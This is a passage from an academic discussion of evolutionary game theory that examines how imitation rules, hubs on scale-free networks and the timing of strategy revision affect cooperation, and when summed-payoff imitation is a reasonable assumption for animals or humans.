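A single revision does not show what the neighbours do or how the order of events affects the result. Under unconditional imitation the cooperating hub does not switch, but neighbours copy a high-payoff defecting hub as readily as a cooperating one. In simulations by Roca and colleagues, hubs did not always help cooperation under this rule. Cardillo and colleagues cite a case on scale-free networks in which, under the same rule, having players revise one at a time instead of all at once made a large difference.

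The claim therefore holds for snowdrift games, and for prisoner's dilemmas with S near zero, if individuals imitate, selection is strong, and payoffs are summed over interactions.

Whether these conditions are reasonable depends on the population. Total payoffs make sense for animals that get food from every partner. For human populations, the modeller would have to argue that people can see and rely on one another's totals. *From Discrete to Continuous Mixed Populations of Conformists, Nonconformists, and Imitators* (2026) justifies copying the highest earners by supposing that people cannot reliably evaluate their own payoffs. That assumption may fit newcomers to a market, but it is a weak justification in a donation game whose payoffs everyone knows.
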